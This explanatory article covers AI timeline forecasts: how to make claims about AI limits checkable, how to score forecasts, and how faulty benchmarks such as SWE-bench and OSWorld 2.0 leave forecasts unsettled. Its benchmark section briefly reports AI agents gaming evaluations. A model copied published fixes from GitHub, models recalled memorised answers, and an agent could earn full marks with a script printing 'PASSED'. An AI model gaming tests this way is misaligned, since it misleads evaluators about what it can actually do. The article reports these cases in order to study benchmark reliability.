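# Checkable forecasts about the limits of current AI models, and how to test claims of short timelines

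## What short-timeline claims say and why they are hard to check

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters with short timelines think this will probably happen within about five years. Others expect it to take decades, and some of them think current methods lack something that bigger models and more data will not supply. The disagreement matters because governments, companies and researchers would prepare differently for 2028 than for 2050. It is hard to settle, partly because people on both sides often make claims that no event could prove wrong.

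Most of the argument concerns language models, which are large neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. Developers then train them further, on people's ratings and on problems with checkable answers, until they follow instructions and work through problems step by step. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A language model only produces text on its own. It becomes an agent when software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program or editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

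### Timelines and their targets

A careful timeline spreads probability over many dates. Because a spread is awkward to quote, forecasters usually give the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A year in a headline may not be the median. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, was named after a year that its authors considered one of the most likely single years. One of them, Eli Lifland, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the lead author's median had already moved later by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

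People also forecast different things under the same word. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, from the first AI with some particular ability to the death of everyone. The targets that matter most for the forecasts below are these:

- An automated coder, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it for the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would part with its human software engineers sooner than write code without AI.
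- A superhuman AI researcher marks roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now forecast mainly this.
- Top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- High-level machine intelligence has two definitions in circulation. One asks for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, and the other for machines that outperform people at every task.
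- Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but forecasters draw the line in different places. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, settle for "most economically valuable work" at or above human level.

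The choice of target can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians for the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two targets to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. They also attribute the gap to wording, which seems the better explanation for much of it, since machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably fill every occupation. The July 2026 question list on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast questions with written rules, showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

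AI can also gain an ability long before that ability affects the economy. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across whole sectors. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

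Several prominent forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers still ran the R&D, with AI mostly assisting them.

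Five days later, AI Futures announced that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. Lifland's own median for that milestone had been about 2030. Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small group whose premises are still hotly disputed.

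Other forecasters answer different questions. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*; in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a panel of experts alongside superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. According to Lee's (2026) summary in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, its definition of AGI requires AI to outdo a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median forecasts only on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance.

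| Forecaster | Made in | Target | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures authors | Nov 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Metaculus |
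| Superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | Median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | Median 2050 | Lee |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

The Metaculus, Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts figures all predate METR's report, so some of the spread in the table comes from differences in what people knew when they answered. Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasting sites have to narrow "AGI" to something concrete so that a question can be settled. Narrow targets are easier to reach, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

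### The two cases in outline

People who expect AGI soon begin with what has been driving progress. Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility because four things would keep working through 2028: bigger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation spent on each answer, and better software for agents. In October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) wrote that all four had kept working so far, and that superforecasters, AI researchers and he himself had all expected slower progress. The case also rests on the steady growth in the length of task that models can finish, and on a feedback loop: AI that helps with AI research produces better AI, which helps more. METR's estimate is the most direct evidence that the loop has started. AI Futures says that even without further acceleration, a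 straight-line extension of the recent pace gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she too wants far more concrete evidence than the public has.

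Sceptics argue that language models learn regularities from text, and that further training sharpens their skill wherever a program can check the answer. Neither process necessarily gives a model a causal model (an understanding of what causes what) or the ability to notice that its picture of a situation is wrong and still reach its goal. If so, more scale improves the skills that models already have but may not add these missing ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks hide this gap because they include only tasks that can be scored mechanically. He adds that figures on work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the famous trend lines imply, and that the difference is growing. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

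Supporters and sceptics of short timelines agree on more than they appear to. Hassabis told an interviewer in April 2026 that current systems do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks and still make basic logical mistakes, and that researchers must fix these problems before AGI. He still expects AGI by 2029. He disagrees with many sceptics about how soon the problems will be fixed, and by what means.

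### Why one event rarely settles the matter

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper used this test to distinguish scientific claims from others. "No computer will beat the world chess champion in a match before 2000" was falsifiable, and IBM's Deep Blue falsified it in 1997. Forecasts that give a probability are harder to falsify. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, with 20% for each year from 2027 to 2030 and the other 20% for later or never. If 2027 passes without AGI, the remaining outcomes had a combined probability of 80%, of which 60 points fall by the end of 2030. The forecaster's chance of AGI by then should drop to 60/80, or 75%. It should drop to 40/60, about 67%, after a second year without AGI, and to 50% after a third. Even if 2030 also passes without AGI, that doesn't refute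 the original forecast, which gave this outcome a 20% chance.

Waiting for the deadline is therefore a slow way to test a forecast. Earlier evidence can help decide between two views to the extent that one made it much more probable than the other did. The AI Futures forecasters found such evidence against their own model. In August 2026 even their most aggressive forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. When they derived that figure from METR's report, they concluded that their model was wrong and began to look for the faulty assumption. If the measurement is sound, a result that a forecaster thought so unlikely should change the forecast a lot.

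It helps that these forecasters had said beforehand what would change their forecasts. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list the reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. A reply in the discussion under that update named what would shorten the forecast further: a clear upward bend in the task-length trend, solid studies of how much AI speeds up coders, or revenue from AI coding that approaches the combined income of all software engineers. Forecasts have also moved later, as Lifland's median for AGI did from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 that July and 2035 in November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. Probabilistic forecasts should be revised in both directions on stated evidence, though an unfriendly reader may see only a date that keeps being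 postponed. An outsider needs a dated record to tell such revisions from evasion.

"AGI is near" offers no such record, because it contains neither a threshold nor a deadline. Adding a year is not enough if AGI remains undefined. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and, as Lee objects, gives no definition. Benaich grades his predictions every autumn, so next year he could count this one as right or wrong on the same facts. "Language models do not really understand" is also hard to check, because it doesn't rule out any result. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a major mathematical problem posed more than 150 years ago. A critic can accept the proof and reply that a search guided by an automatic proof checker needs no understanding.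 Similarly, someone who believes AGI is near can respond to any failure by saying that the next model will fix it.

Better-defined claims can still be hard to check from outside. No company will ever have to choose between firing its engineers and giving up AI, so deciding whether an automated coder exists requires judging what a company's managers would do. The November forecast for 2027 holds only if nobody deliberately slows development by much, so checking it requires deciding how much slowing counts. The evidence may also stay secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

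Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which predates METR's report, restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 precisely enough for events to prove it true or false, and puts its chance at about 6%. Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute, though. Anthropic's safety policy uses the term "dramatically accelerated progress" for when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above that threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, reading METR's report against the same policy, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

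## How to write a forecast that can be checked and scored

A forecast is checkable when someone with no stake in the result could grade it from its text alone. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) contrasts an unfalsifiable claim, that AI will be as smart as people with PhDs, with a testable one, that it will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

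### The parts of a checkable forecast

Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives a 40% probability to an AI system being able to watch videos of chess games and reliably tell when a player has broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move any piece they deliberately touch. Even for a skill this small, the forecaster has to settle many details in advance.

The forecast has to state which systems count. "Any model" includes those that companies use only internally, which outsiders usually cannot test, so the question may stay open long after the event. Limiting the forecast to models on public sale avoids this problem but makes the expected date later. The forecast also has to state which tools the systems may use. Carlini counts anything that works without human input, including a language model that searches the internet or writes and runs programs. *Frontier Large Language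 Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested whether models can plan without any tools. A model that wrote and ran a search program to find its plans would count under Carlini's definition but break the rules of the planning test.

A forecast needs to describe the task precisely enough for someone to write new examples, because the model may have been trained on the old ones. It also needs to state a success rate, since a model may do something once years before it can do it nearly every time. Khoja's criteria, for example, require the system to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and to give reasonable grounds for its decision in more than 90% of the cases that people find ambiguous.

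A budget limits the money, computing time or number of attempts an AI can use. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, records a bet by the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for *Annals*, a leading mathematics journal. He allowed at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Without a limit, a company could win such a bet with an effort that nobody would repeat.

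The deadline needs a date and a rule about what must have happened by then, because a model can have an ability for months before anyone tests it. One workable rule is that the model must be on sale by the deadline and that testers have another 90 days to try it. A forecast of "never" should also have a deadline, such as "not before 2030". Without one, events can refute the forecast but can't confirm it, so its author can't get credit for being right.

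A forecast needs a judge, preferably a computer program if the task allows it. Corrêa and colleagues used a validator that runs through a plan step by step and accepts it only if every action is legal and the goal is reached. For vaguer questions, a named person can judge. Taylor's collection includes a $1,000 bet on whether AI will have produced "any interesting math research" by the end of 2030. "Interesting" has no precise definition, but the two sides agreed that the mathematician Daniel Litt will decide who wins.

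The author should also list what voids the question, such as the owner of a test withdrawing it or finding that its answer key is wrong. Conditions that one side controls are open to abuse. If a question is void whenever a company declines to publish a figure, the company can avoid being scored on a bad forecast by withholding the figure. Naming a second source or counting an unpublished figure as a "no" prevents this.

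The last part of a forecast is its probability. Without one, a grader can record only whether the forecaster was right, and can't tell a lucky guess from a well-founded conviction.

### A forecast that graders could not agree on

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected a world "in three to six months" where AI writes 90% of the code, and that in twelve months "we may be" in one where it writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was answering a question about jobs, and he added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions.

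The press soon stated the claim more firmly. Fortune (2025) wrote that AI "will be writing 90% of all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from his claim about the following year. The six months ended on 10 September 2025, and by then nobody had agreed on whose code he meant, what counted as code, or who would count it.

A little over seven months after the talk, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took the reading most favourable to Amodei, that he meant Anthropic's own code. It estimated, partly from private conversations with staff, that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into a shared code base, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting scripts that someone runs once and throws away would bring the company's figure closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood graded the forecast as false and said it looked substantially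 worse if it covered all professional software.

Amodei disagreed, saying in an interview that Redwood quotes that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, according to Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

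Figures from inside Anthropic did not settle the matter either. Boris Cherny, who leads work on its coding agent, said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, put Claude's share of merged code in May at more than 80%. The two numbers are hard to reconcile unless Cherny was rounding up or counting something else.

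Some graders objected to the measure itself. Taylor marked the claim "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines was not a relevant metric. John Gruber had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but decided in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90% of the lines produced that day. He still thought the figure misleading, because AI was producing software that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers write a million lines, as many as the year before, and AI adds nine million lines to projects that would not otherwise have existed, AI writes 90% of the code without having taken over any of the programmers' work.

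So people could agree on nearly all the facts and still grade the forecast differently. The version below removes that ambiguity and keeps Redwood's interpretation of whose code the forecast was about.

| Part | What Amodei said | A version that can be graded |
|---|---|---|
| System | "AI" | Any AI model, with or without tools |
| Task | Writing "the code" | Lines merged into Anthropic's own code bases, excluding training data and copied outside code |
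| Success rate | 90% | At least 90% of lines merged in the 30 days before the deadline; a line is AI's if no person typed or changed it |
| Budget | Nothing | No limit |
| Deadline | "three to six months" | 10 September 2025 |
| Judge | Nobody | An outside auditor who can read the code's full history and reports by 31 October 2025 |
| Void if | Nothing | Anthropic stops operating before the deadline; refusing the auditor access counts as "no" |
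| Probability | "I think" | 65% |

The 65% is Redwood's guess at what Amodei's words implied for the six-month mark. If Redwood's estimate of the merged share was about right, this forecast resolves to "no", regardless of any throwaway script or exceptional team.

The rewritten forecast leaves out jobs, which were what listeners cared about. Amodei told Patel that AI writing 90% of lines had always been "a very weak criterion". He said the next stages were AI writing every line, then AI doing 90% and later 100% of the tasks that software engineers do today, and finally 90% less demand for engineers. Each stage needs a separate forecast. Redwood would have preferred predictions about which engineering tasks AI could do alone and how much it sped engineers up. Both are harder to measure than lines of code, so a forecaster may have to accept a cruder measure to get a clear result.

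### Writing down a limit before the next model appears

The claim that language models cannot plan came from a series of studies that began around 2023. Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For example, a truck in Paris with a package for London has to drive there and then unload. Specialised programs called classical planners have done this for decades, but early language models failed at simple cases. The usual test had puzzles with at most five blocks to rearrange.

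The claim that language models "cannot plan" has no deadline, task or success rate. A sceptic in late 2023 could have written this instead: "Before 1 January 2027, no language model working without tools will find valid plans for more than half of 360 new problems, drawn from eight types of problem in the 2023 International Planning Competition. A validator program will check the plans. I put the probability of this forecast being correct at 90%."

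Corrêa and colleagues later ran almost exactly this test. They generated 45 new problems of each type, some with up to 477 blocks, and also made a version with random strings in place of every meaningful name. The second version shows whether a model relies on what words like "truck" and "drive" usually imply.

| System | Solved of 360, ordinary names | Solved of 360, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
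| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 would have refuted the sceptic's forecast. If the forecast had specified scrambled names, GPT-5 would have fallen short of the 181 needed to refute it, but Gemini 3 Pro would have passed. Even with scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had before the names were scrambled.

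The sceptic's forecast would have held for much longer if it had set a tight limit on computing resources. Each classical planner ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to run. The forecast "Language models cannot plan with as few computing resources as classical planners" was still true when the study appeared.

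So was "language models cannot reliably find the shortest plan". The 360 problems accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest. Researchers have since moved to that question. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts that models can plan and examines how good their plans are. Moving to a harder question is reasonable once an easier one has an answer. It becomes a problem when someone who said "cannot plan" in 2023 says in 2026 that they meant shortest plans all along, because without a written record nobody can show otherwise.

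In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, written days before he joined Anthropic, Carlini (2025) observes that when a model passes a supposed limit, people tend to reply that the real limit lies further on. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to "pre-commit now to a specific line" whose crossing would change their mind. He suggests four candidate limits, including that models cannot learn from a few examples and that they cannot reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. He considered three of the four already partly refuted. He found the fourth, that models cannot generate new knowledge, hard to state formally because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem.

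A forecast about the limits of AI models has to be written down before the next model is released. If the author would have adjusted the claim to fit either outcome, the claim doesn't predict either one, and the result can't count for or against it. Committing early also helps test whether a limit belongs to the whole method or only to the current model, since that depends on whether later models, which the author has not seen, fail in the same place.

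A forecast about a limit of AI can still be hard to score after it is written down. In January 2026, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, amid news of theorems proved by AI, its author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but she then found it "more ambiguous than I assumed". A more precise version would state how much human help the paper may contain and whether it must be published or only accepted.

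### Scoring the probabilities

Once outcomes are known, a scoring rule gives each probability a score. Under the two most common rules, better forecasts get lower scores. For N yes-or-no questions, let p be the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" on each question, and let o be 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no.

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability given to what actually happened)

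Suppose forecaster A gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, while forecaster B gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first event happens and the other two do not.

| Event | Outcome | A says | B says | A, Brier | B, Brier | A, log | B, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| 2 | No | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.204 | 0.916 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
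| Mean | | | | 0.18 | 0.257 | 0.511 | 0.707 |

A scores better under both rules despite a worse answer on the second event. B did slightly worse than a forecaster who answered 50% every time, which would score 0.25 and 0.693.

Under both rules, forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on what they report, and it is smallest when q = p. The expected log score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting its slope to zero also gives q = p. Scoring by the distance between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% would expect a distance of 0.42 if they reported 70% and 0.30 if they reported 100%. Under the Brier rule, the same exaggeration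 worsens their expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

The log score penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.98 and 0.9998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave the event no chance would get an infinite log score. The log score therefore suits questions about improbable but important events. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a chance of less than 4% to the acceleration that METR later estimated, so his log score would be more than 3.2 if a grader accepted the estimate.

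The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable one forecaster's view made the actual outcomes as the other's did. Treating the events as independent, A gave the actual outcomes a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216, and B gave them 0.12. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.8, and its natural logarithm is 0.588, the gap between their total scores. Redwood's author applied this to Amodei's forecast and estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. One bit is a factor of two, so he thought his own view had made the actual outcome slightly more than twice as probable as Amodei's had.

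A likelihood ratio of 1.8 is weak evidence. Someone who initially thought A and B were equally likely to have the right probabilities should now be only 64% sure that A's are right. The result could easily be luck. A gets the better Brier score whenever the first event happens and the third does not, and that would occur 30% of the time even if B's probabilities were exactly right.

Adding questions makes scores more reliable, but slowly. Imagine 50 events that each have a true probability of 50%. One forecaster says 50% every time and another says 60%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score if 28 or more of the events happen, which has about a 24% chance. With 500 events, the second forecaster's chance of getting the better score falls to about 1%. Few sets of AI forecasts are that large, and the forecasts in them often depend on one another. Ten predictions that all come true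 if AI research speeds up, and all fail if it doesn't, are closer to one test than to ten. Scores are also comparable only when people answered the same questions, since anyone can get a good score by choosing easy ones.

A large set of graded forecasts also shows how well calibrated a forecaster is, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% will happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative, for example by answering 50% to every question in a set where half the answers are yes.

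### Carlini's quizzes

Carlini has built two quizzes that apply these rules to beliefs about AI. In one, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), a player sees a question and enters the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered it correctly. The questions range from the capital of France to the best move in a chess position. The quiz then reports the player's average log score, compares it with other players' scores and points out any overconfidence.

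One player's results page, which Carlini lets players share, also lists the other players' average loss on each of 28 questions. On 26 questions that average was worse than 0.69, the score for answering 50%, and across all 28 it was about 1.4. A few very confident mistakes can cause losses this high. The largest loss on the page is 6.9, the penalty for giving 0.1% to what actually happened. One mistake of that size and nine correct answers at 90% confidence average 0.79, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Carlini seems to have chosen questions that would surprise people, so players probably look worse here than they would on a random sample. The results still suggest that many people were far too sure of what GPT-4 could do, even though the model already existed and they could have tried it.

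The 2024 quiz asks about 30 questions on the future, such as whether people will be able to buy a robot that does the laundry and how much the leading AI companies will be worth. The deadlines are in 2027 and 2030. Half the questions ask for the probability of a yes, and the other half ask for a range that the player is 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini promised to e-mail players every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their forecasts and tell them how accurate these had been so far.

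In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) published the spread of answers to a forecasting quiz less than three months after it opened, before anyone could grade them. One question asked players for a 90% range for the share of entrants in a programming contest that the best AI system would beat. Their ranges were so narrow and so widely scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Over many questions, well-calibrated 90% ranges should contain the truth about 90% of the time. Carlini saw the same pattern throughout the quiz, which shows that the players as a group were overconfident whatever happens by 2027. He thought this applied both to people who expect AGI to take everyone's job and to people who dismiss AI as a fad.

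Counting how many ranges contain the truth is a poor way to score them, because a forecaster who always answers "0 to 100%" never misses. Statisticians use an interval score that also penalizes width. For a 90% range, it adds the width to 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside the range, and lower scores are better. Suppose the best system turns out to beat 95% of the contest's entrants. The range 0–100 scores 100, the range 85–99 scores 14, and the range 60–80 scores 320, with 20 for the width and 300 for the miss.

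## When a test result does not settle the forecast

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome that both sides accept. Forecasters often choose a benchmark score because it is public and dated. But the tests may be faulty, the score may follow a different rule from the one the forecaster had in mind, or the model that would have reached it may never go on sale, all of which happened in 2026.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

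From 2024 until early 2026, AI companies commonly reported their models' programming ability as a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. It writes a change, which is then run against tests it cannot see. The programmers who fixed the original bug wrote those tests to check their own work, not for a benchmark. OpenAI tried to remove unfair problems when it built the set by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates.

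The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests require a detail that the problem doesn't mention. For example, one test for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix fails if its function has a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the problem leaves out.

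Those faulty problems number 82, about a sixth of the set. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score 83.6%. A forecast of 90% therefore implied that a model would pass at least 32 problems with unfair tests or misleading descriptions.

A model can pass such problems if it remembers the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Google's needed only a problem's ID. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model mentioned in its reasoning which release of the software had introduced the setting that the hidden tests required. So a sceptic's forecast that scores would stall could come true because the tests were bad, or an optimist's that they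 would keep rising because the models had seen the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder leaks. That benchmark has 731 public tasks, which usually take longer. Its best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a panel of five engineers per task counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

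A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. A model with internet access can also look up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

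OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so it helps that outsiders have checked the second one. Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or discarded 480. Their total is much higher than OpenAI's partly because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control how grading runs. Their new version has 642 tasks, cuts off internet access and grades each solution on a clean copy of the system. Previously, an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the new version.

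Suppose someone had forecast that no model would reach 90% on SWE-bench Pro before 2027. The forecast is wrong on the new version of the benchmark but may be right on the original, depending on whether the model can reach GitHub. A third version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revises 102 tasks and blocks a list of websites. Under those rules, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, which would lower its score by about 23 points.

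Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, accept output that reviewers found defective, and Epoch AI had to reissue its FrontierMath problems after finding errors. Such faults especially affect forecasts about who will lead. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on its top 30 entries. The stricter tests rejected about a fifth of the fixes that had passed, and all 30 entries changed rank.

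### Two scores from one run

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can do office work by operating a computer through its screen. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and e-mails, while new e-mails arrive that change what the claim should say. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Tasks in the original OSWorld, a separate and much easier test, take about two minutes. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the Verified version of the original and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

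That 20.6% counts only tasks that the agent completed in full. Each task also has about 27 checkpoints on average, which earn partial credit. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two formulas. For N tasks, with sᵢ the share of credit earned on task i:

Partial score = (100/N) × sum of sᵢ

Binary score = (100/N) × number of tasks with sᵢ = 1

An agent that earned 95% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 95 and a binary score of 0. Real agents show a smaller gap between the two scores.

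| Agent | Binary score | Partial score | Partial ÷ binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 3.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6 | 22.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 21.5 | 7.7 |

A forecast that some agent would pass 50% on OSWorld 2.0 by July 2026 was right if a single run is scored with partial credit, and wrong if the same run is scored on finished tasks only. The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but loses to it on finished tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its largest model scores 21.2 on finished tasks and 53.3 with partial credit, which puts it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 under one rule and behind it under the other.

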